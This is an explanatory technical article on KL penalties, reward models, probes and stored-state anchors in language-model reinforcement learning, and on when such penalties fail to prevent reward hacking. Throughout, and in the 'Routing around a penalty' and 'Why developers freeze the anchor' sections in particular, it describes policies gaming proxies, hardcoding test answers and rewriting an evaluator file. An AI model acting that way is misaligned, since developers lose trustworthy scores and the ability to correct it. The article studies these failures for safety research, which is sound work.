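# When a training penalty tied to a frozen model holds up under optimization

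## What a penalty tied to a frozen component is

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model in training is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Behaviour that nobody wanted can also score highly, so developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy strays from a fixed standard. The standard usually comes from a frozen component, whose parameters do not change during the run, such as a copy of the model saved at the start of the run. A frozen component that supplies a penalty or a reward is called an anchor.

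### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The restraint is needed because the score used in training (the proxy reward) is rarely the same as the quality developers want (the true reward). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute. A designer might reasonably reward average speed instead, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Once reinforcement learning optimized speed alone, that correlation no longer held, and commutes became longer than under the ordinary driving policy.

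This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define poor performance relative to a base policy. In their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimization leaves the true reward below what that policy achieved.

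In milder cases, the score rises but quality doesn't change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system whose revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used wording the judge was more likely to approve, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. An error in the proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, though. Wahi points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

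The effect of training on a proxy depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard and how long training pushes the score up. This pressure depends on the number of steps, the learning rate, the scale of the reward and the number of samples. Moderate pressure on a decent proxy often improves the true reward. Past a point that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold, further gains in the proxy lower the true reward, and training beyond that point is over-optimization. Over-optimization can go unnoticed for a long time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

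### The penalized objective

Nearly all the methods at issue fit one formula:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(\theta;F)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is an answer sampled from the policy π with weights θ, r is the reward, Ω is the penalty, and F is the frozen component. The coefficient λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the reward. When λ is zero the penalty has no effect, and when λ is very large the policy hardly changes. Training changes θ but not F or, in the standard set-up, the rule by which r scores an answer. The values of r and Ω still change at every step because the policy's outputs and internals change.

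Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the same objective as reward minus λ times a regularizer. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers instead of pursuing a score, training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the penalty. The coefficient λ is usually constant, but it can change during training. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models used a controller that raised the coefficient by up to 2% per update when the policy had drifted beyond a target and lowered it when the policy had drifted less.

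### Four kinds of anchor

**The output distribution.** The most common anchor is a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version of the policy, usually the one from which training started. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model to the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

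The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy comes to favour one of them by 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the policy abandons one of the two answers altogether, the divergence rises to 0.69. If the policy places half of its probability on an answer to which the reference model gave one chance in a thousand, that answer alone contributes 3.1 nats. The penalty therefore weighs most heavily on outputs that were improbable before training. For comparison, Wahi cites a bound by which sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score shifts the output distribution by at most about 1.8 nats.

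There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training software estimates the divergence. The policy generates an answer, both models assign a log-probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and the software adds up the differences. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical implementations apply the penalty to each token but give the reward only once, at the end of the answer. The penalty's coefficient is usually called β. Lambert finds that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use a KL penalty as of 2026, although several recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents have dropped it.

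**Finished text.** A reward model is a network that scores outputs. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, train the network to score the preferred one higher, and then freeze its weights. A judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade answers. Both receive only the prompt and the finished answer, with no information about how the policy produced it. This kind of anchor normally supplies r rather than the term multiplied by λ, but the difference matters little here because a penalty is a negative reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes standard chatbot training, which uses two anchors at once, a reward model that drives the policy towards higher scores and a reference model that holds it back.

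**Hidden states.** As a network processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or the activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from those numbers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. A stronger model with web search labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. During reinforcement learning, whenever a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the policy (the model being trained) had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes graded the retractions and corrections by reading the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the policy's text. A developer could also attach a fixed probe to the policy itself, but training can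 then change the activations that the probe reads.

**Weights or stored hidden states.** The last kind of anchor is a set of saved numbers, and the penalty is a distance from them. The simplest version measures the distance between the policy's current weights and its starting weights. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) store hidden states instead. They consider a company that lets customers fine-tune a safe model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. Before fine-tuning, the company runs the safe model on a few dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, and saves the final hidden state for each. During fine-tuning, the penalty is the mean squared distance between the current states and the saved ones. The main experiments use eight requests and a λ of 50. Lu and colleagues chose the final hidden state because it goes straight into the unembedding layer, which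 turns it into scores for the next token. They therefore treat it as a bottleneck that every route to the unwanted output must pass through.

### Routing around a penalty

A policy can satisfy a penalty and still keep the behaviour the penalty was meant to remove. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, calls this routing around. In its example, a model trained on many texts that do mathematics in the voice of a pirate improves at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer might try to prevent the pirate speech by deleting the direction that corresponds to it from every weight update. According to the essay, this fails because pirate speech still helps the model fit the data, so the model comes to express it in some other way.

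In a more serious case, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while constraining its weights to stay close to those of the safe original. Between step 60 and step 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of responses that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 8% to 73%.

None of this requires intent. Each training update estimates which small change in the weights would most improve the objective, then makes that change. The calculation does not distinguish a change the developers wanted from one that earns the same score by other means. Wahi observes that the optimizer does not need to represent the evaluator's weakness, because preferring high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that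 the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer's intent.

The term "routing around" applies whether or not a model aims at its reward. Researchers disagree about whether language models ever do. Turner, in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that the hacking observed so far consists almost entirely of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to software tests directly into the code, and that models are not pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Wang and colleagues expect more deliberate behaviour from capable models, which they think can come to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task.

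### Why developers freeze the anchor

One reason is that frozen components save money. A reference model needs no labels or further training, only memory and an extra pass over each answer. Lu and colleagues compute their saved hidden states just once, before fine-tuning begins. Probes save the most money. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work on false statements, puts the cost of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with a language model and web search as the grader.

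Another reason to freeze the component is stability. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same answer will keep earning the same score. *RRC* (2026) examines what happens without that assumption in a method that rewards an answer according to how many comparison answers it beats. If the comparison answers come from the current policy, every update changes what an answer has to beat. If they come from a fixed reference policy, the reward for a given answer does not depend on θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero and the usual update rule applies. Freezing also makes experiments easier to interpret. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains chemistry models against a frozen judge as a control variable, so improvements must come from the policy rather than from the two models changing together.

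Finally, training cannot edit a frozen anchor directly. This matters most for probes. Goodfire warns that if developers attach a probe to the policy's own activations and backpropagate through it, the probe usually stops working while the behaviour remains. Training cannot disable the probe this way if it runs on a frozen copy, because the policy can then affect the score only through the text it writes.

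Freezing the anchor protects only its parameters. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding task in which running the program produced the score and the policy could rewrite the evaluator. The policy's first attempts at hacking failed, and it went back to solving the problems. It returned to hacking once the shortcut brought more reward than further improvement. This required changing only a file the policy could access, not the weights of a scoring model.

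### What freezing leaves open

Freezing a component fixes the function it computes, but not the inputs it receives or what those inputs mean. Wang and colleagues note that human raters tend to prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, and reward models pick up the pattern. Training against such a model then produces answers padded with repetition. The reward model still gives the same credit for length, even though length is no longer a sign of thoroughness. A KL penalty slows this process without correcting it. *Controllable AI* describes the penalty as limiting drift but not repairing a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation. Each kind of anchor has its own version of this problem.

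| Anchor | What stays fixed | What it reads | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The weights of the saved copy | Token probabilities in text that the policy samples | Which texts the policy samples, and what they do |
| Reward model or judge | The scoring model's weights and instructions | The prompt and the finished answer | Length, style and content, away from the examples behind the score |
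| Probe | The classifier, and the network under it if that is a frozen copy | Hidden states | The text being read; on the policy's own activations, also how the network encodes the concept |
| Stored weights or hidden states | The saved numbers | A distance from them | Whatever the distance does not measure, including behaviour on other prompts |

A penalty computed from a frozen component may stop restraining the behaviour it was built to restrain after long training against it, and there are three views on when this happens. One is that staying close to a reference model limits the damage a flawed reward can do. Another is that training will exploit any fixed target, given enough pressure. The third is that the outcome depends on what the frozen component measures, and on whether the unwanted behaviour can occur without changing that measurement. These views differ on five questions: whether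 a small KL divergence prevents reward hacking, whether a policy can learn to exploit a frozen reward model or judge, whether a model can change what a fixed probe reads, whether limits on weights and hidden states remain effective, and whether developers should freeze the component, update it or drop it.

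## The view that staying close to a reference model limits the damage

The argument for the KL penalty is that a reward model scores most reliably on text like its training examples, which are mostly ordinary outputs, many of them written by the reference model or a close relative. A policy that stays near the reference model keeps writing such text, which limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. Mathematically, one can derive the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for any penalty coefficient, and a standard inequality caps how far the average error can rise for a given divergence.

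### Early experiments with human feedback

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to summarize articles and to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four outputs to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning maximized a penalized version of its score:

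$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own outputs, equals β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this penalty rewards variety, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and relevant in the style tasks, where raters judged only style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. When the researchers optimized an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, the model produced gibberish.

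A coding error then showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping it acceptable. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL term still held the policy to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same method to summarize Reddit posts. Their reference model had already learned to summarize from human examples. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated examples. They also trained policies against one frozen reward model, varying the penalty coefficient. Light optimization improved the summaries. With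 heavier optimization, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

This is good evidence that distance from the reference model matters, but weaker evidence that the penalty is a special way of controlling that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. Whatever the penalty coefficient, policies at the same divergence did equally well on a "gold" reward model, which stood in for true preferences. This result may be sensitive to training settings, according to the paper.

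### The policy that maximizes the penalized objective

Fix a prompt x, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. The objective for that prompt is:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

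The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this new distribution, the objective becomes:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

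Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this proof in an appendix, and Ziegler and colleagues had already used the result to estimate the best reward their policies could reach.

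In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large β hardly tilts the distribution, while a small one concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the constant cancels in the division by Z(x).

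### A hack that starts at one in 10,000

Suppose the reference model produces some hack once in 10,000 outputs, and the hack earns 1 more reward than the other answers, which all score the same. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Hack rate at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
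| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% | 9.2 |

At β = 0.2, the penalty keeps the hack uncommon even though it scores best. Halving β to 0.1 makes the hack the usual output. The optimal policy hacks more than half the time once β falls below about 0.109, which is the hack's score advantage divided by the logarithm of the odds against it under the reference model.

The divergence explains why the change is so abrupt. Raising the hack's rate to one half costs:

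$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999}\approx 3.9\ \text{nats}$$

Raising the hack's probability from one in 10,000 to one half increases the average reward by about 0.5. The penalty is 0.78 at β = 0.2, which is more than the gain, and 0.39 at β = 0.1, which is less. The penalty also grows slowly as the hack gets rarer. If the hack starts at one in a million, the KL divergence at one half is 6.2 nats, so making the hack a hundred times rarer adds only 2.3 nats.

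Early work used a weaker penalty than this threshold requires. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage of 1 in the example is one standard deviation. They used a β of 0.1 when training models to summarize news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.03, the optimal policy would produce the example's hack almost every time.

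Real policies usually don't reach the optimum. In the sentiment task with an automatic score, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the reward their policy earned after 2 million outputs and the estimated best reward at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. A short run may therefore be safer partly because it is unfinished, and a longer run with the same β would lose that protection.

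### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) justifies the penalty by showing that the optimal policy π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over what is plausible before new evidence arrives, and multiplies it by the strength of the evidence for each possibility. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the posterior, or updated distribution.

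In the hack example, the reference model is the prior, and it gives hacking log-odds of −9.2. The reward is the evidence, and it adds 1/β. At β = 0.2 the total is −4.2, so hacking remains unlikely, but at β = 0.1 the total is +0.8, so hacking becomes more likely than not.

Korbak and colleagues start by noting that, without a penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the single best output, or on a few outputs that tie for best. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output. A language model that always gives the same answer is of little use, and its probabilities no longer carry information about uncertainty. The penalty prevents this collapse by training the policy to match a whole distribution rather than find one best answer.

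Korbak and colleagues support this reading by comparing methods. Reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but also minimizes a divergence from a target distribution, gets results comparable to those of the penalized objective. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. However, the comparison concerns fluency and variety, and provides little evidence about whether the target distribution is a good one.

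The Bayesian reading is only as sound as its evidence. It works perfectly in an example from Korbak and colleagues. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned by Bayes' rule on the text being inoffensive. A β of 0.1 raises that probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each found the text inoffensive. A small β is therefore hard to justify when all the evidence comes from one reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy and that policies can exploit its mistakes. They also say that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

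### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

The derivation uses the exact divergence, which training software can only estimate. The simplest estimator, k1, is the sum of log-probability differences described earlier. Suppose the policy gave the three tokens in an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.4. The differences are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which sum to zero even though the models disagree about two of the tokens. The average over many samples is correct, but the estimate from a single answer can be misleading or even negative.

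A second estimator, k3, computes ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. For the same tokens it gives 0.19, 0 and 0.31, a total of 0.5. It is never negative, has the same average as k1, and usually varies less.

An accurate estimate can still train the policy badly, because training follows the gradient of the penalty and not its value. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the options:

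| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test results |
| k1 in the loss | Zero, so no restraint | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but weaker test results |

The second row is surprising because k1 measures the divergence correctly. But the reference model's probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so differentiating k1 removes it. The remaining gradient averages to zero because a distribution's probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty contributes only noise.

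The last row matters more in practice because GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts k3 in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this differs from putting k1 in the reward. With k1 in the reward, the force pushing an answer's probability back down is proportional to log(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the answer becomes more common than it was under the reference model. With k3 in the loss, the force is proportional to 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. For a hack whose probability has risen from one in 10,000 to one half, the first expression is 8.5 and the second is just under 1.

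This changes the hack example drastically. Shah and colleagues show that k3 in the loss amounts to penalizing the forward KL divergence, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each token. The two models trade places in the formula, so the average runs over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. If a single token decides whether the policy hacks, the optimal hack rate q then satisfies:

$$1=\beta\left[\frac{1-p}{1-q}-\frac{p}{q}\right],\qquad p=0.0001$$

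The solution is a hacking rate very close to 1 − β. At β = 0.2, the policy would hack about 80% of the time, compared with 1.5% under the standard penalty. The reassuring results in this section therefore apply only to runs that implement the penalty as described.

Shah and colleagues also found that a correctly implemented penalty had practical benefits. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a β of 0.05. Compared with k3 in the loss, k1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university science questions outside the training material. Llama's scores improved by 16% and 4%. In asynchronous training, where some samples come from an outdated copy of the policy, either placement stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty. The reward in these experiments checked each answer against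 a known solution, so the results support the KL penalty as an aid to stable learning more than as a defence against hacking.

### How far an average can move

The optimal policy depends on the reward of every possible answer, which nobody knows in advance. A more general result needs only the divergence and the spread of the errors. Let e be the reward error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference model if its extreme values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number t:

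$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(e-\bar e)}\big]\le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here ē is the average error on the reference model's outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states the following bound for rewards, and it holds equally for their errors:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]\,\big|\le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

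Mathematicians call this a change-of-measure bound because it relates the average of one quantity under two distributions. The upper half follows from the derivation of π*, which shows that no policy can push the penalized objective above β log Z, whatever quantity replaces the reward. When the error e replaces the reward, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that the average error can rise by at most β·KL + σ²/(2β). This limit holds for every positive β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2·KL), which gives the bound. Replacing e with −e gives the lower half.

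If σ is 0.5 and the divergence is 2 nats, the average error can rise by at most 1 point. At 8 nats the limit is 2 points, so four times the divergence allows twice the increase. A developer who sees the proxy reward rise by 3 points at a divergence of 2 nats can therefore conclude that the true reward rose by at least 2. The limit doesn't depend on how the policy found its answers, so a cleverer optimizer cannot exceed it.

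The same mathematics also limits improvement. Mroueh shows that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, it can rise at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence, whatever algorithm is used. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes the same limit on true reward when a developer samples several answers and keeps the best. A divergence large enough to allow a big improvement therefore also allows a big error. The limit on error is useful only if σ is small, and it loosens if the error has heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. For moderately heavier tails, Mroueh's bound gains a term proportional to the divergence itself, and for heavy enough tails there is no bound.

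Harms that either happen or don't need no assumption about tails. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event:

$$\big|P_{\pi}(\text{harm})-P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harm})\big|\le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The same limit applies to the average of any harm scored from 0 to 1. At 0.02 nats, the probability of harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Pinsker's inequality is also loose for rare events. In the hack example at β = 0.2, it allows a rise of 17 points, but the actual rise is 1.5 points. The direct calculation is more useful there because it shows that a policy must diverge from the reference model by at least 3.9 nats to raise the probability of a hack from one in 10,000 to one half.

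These figures are for the divergence over a whole answer, so small drifts per token add up. A drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is more than the 9.2 nats a policy would need to always produce the example's hack. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in the descriptiveness task and 10 in the sentiment task, with continuations of only 24 tokens.

### What the guarantee assumes

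All of these bounds limit the mean error but not the worst answer, so a policy can have a small mean error and still fail seriously on a few prompts. Mroueh's version of the training problem, like the usual objective, averages the divergence over prompts. A policy that matched the reference model exactly on 99% of prompts and always produced the one-in-10,000 hack on the other 1% would have an average divergence of only 0.09 nats.

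The average also covers only prompts like those in training. The mathematics doesn't limit what the policy does on other prompts, where the software never measured the divergence. Some experimental evidence suggests that drift on the training task still helps predict effects on other tasks. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that the divergence from the starting model, measured on a new task's data, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). They also found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model even without an explicit penalty. However, forgetting a skill is different from learning a hack, and a strong correlation across training runs does not limit the damage in any one run.

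The guarantee also needs a reference model that behaves acceptably, since every bound is relative to that model's behavior. If the reference model already hacks in one output out of ten, a policy can raise the rate to one half with a divergence of only 0.5 nats, and the optimal policy at β = 0.2 hacks 94% of the time instead of 1.5%. Developers who periodically reset the reference model to the current policy face the same problem, because the measured divergence returns to zero and any hack the policy has learned becomes part of the new reference.

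## The view that any fixed target will be exploited

Subtracting a penalty from a flawed reward gives the policy a new score to maximize. Any given policy's score stays the same as long as the reward model, the frozen component and the coefficient don't change. The new score may be a better proxy than the reward alone, but it still differs from what the developers want, and pessimists argue that enough search will find a policy that exploits the difference.

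When developers choose the reward, the reference model and β, they also fix the optimal policy π*, usually without knowing how it behaves. Successful training brings the policy ever closer to π*. A β of 0.2 kept the one-in-10,000 hack rare, but a hack with twice the score advantage would become the usual output with the same β.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. In the hackable case, training that moved from one of those policies to the other would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

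A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 1.5 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both measures, so it has a lower score than the first policy but a higher true reward.

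Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize freely, there are always two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When neither exception applies, some small shift in those frequencies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

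Restricting the set of policies rarely helps. The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of policies that score close to the proxy's maximum and the set of nearly deterministic policies. It also includes the set of policies within a given KL divergence of a reference model that gives every action some probability, so the theorem still applies when policies must stay near the reference model.

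Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The corrected theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and a reward model trained on human preferences may not be one.

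The impossibility proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and an objective that is a weighted sum of action frequencies. The KL penalty isn't such a sum, because it depends on the logarithms of the policy's probabilities. A lemma in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* helps cover this case by showing that if a small change to some policy raises one average reward and lowers another, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The argument works for any two quantities that change smoothly with the policy, and the penalized objective does.

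But an objective can be "hackable" even when its disagreement with the true reward is harmless. Suppose the reward model is perfect, a good answer earns 1 and a bad one 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. A policy that gives the good answer 73% of the time has a penalized score of 0.62, while one that gives it 99% of the time scores only 0.35. The second policy has the higher true reward, so the penalized objective is hackable, although its only flaw is that it penalizes departures from the reference model too heavily.

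Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability too restrictive a standard, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to discover it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and mention experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all policies, but it does not show how likely training is to reach a bad one. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, and a KL penalty is an attempt to do that.

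### When the proxy omits something of value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a stronger conclusion by making stronger assumptions. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a machine maximizes a fixed proxy that includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

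| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises true utility at first because revenue and engagement start low, where each unit of resource adds more utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so revenue starts at 0.5 and diversity at 0.07. All four sensitivities are equal when every attribute is at 5. Beyond that point, each gain in the proxy removes more utility from the other attributes than it adds, and true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

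A penalty can improve the outcome and still leave some attributes unprotected. If a penalty holds diversity at 7, the machine maximizes the proxy by raising revenue and engagement to about 5.05 each and cutting well-being to zero. True utility rises from 16 to 17.1, but the entire loss falls on well-being, which neither the proxy nor the penalty covers. If the penalty holds both diversity and well-being at 7, neither falls, but no resources remain for improving anything else and utility stays at 16.

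Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The loss can also be unlimited. In the recommendation example it stops at zero, because a negative value would free no further resources. Suppose instead that there are only two attributes, a in the proxy and c outside it, both starting at zero, and that resources require:

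$$e^a+e^c\le 2$$

The proxy a can never exceed 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Raising a to 0.5 forces the omitted attribute c down to −1.05, and raising it to 0.69 forces c down to −5.07. The last 0.19-point increase in a therefore lowers c by about 4 points, and the loss grows without limit as a approaches its maximum. The general theorem applies when any sufficiently large change is either infeasible or undesirable and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

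These results require a machine that optimizes to the limit and a proxy that omits an attribute competing for the same resources, so they do not apply to a penalty that covers every relevant attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. A KL penalty loosely approximates this remedy by discouraging every change in the output distribution, including changes that nobody thought to list, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

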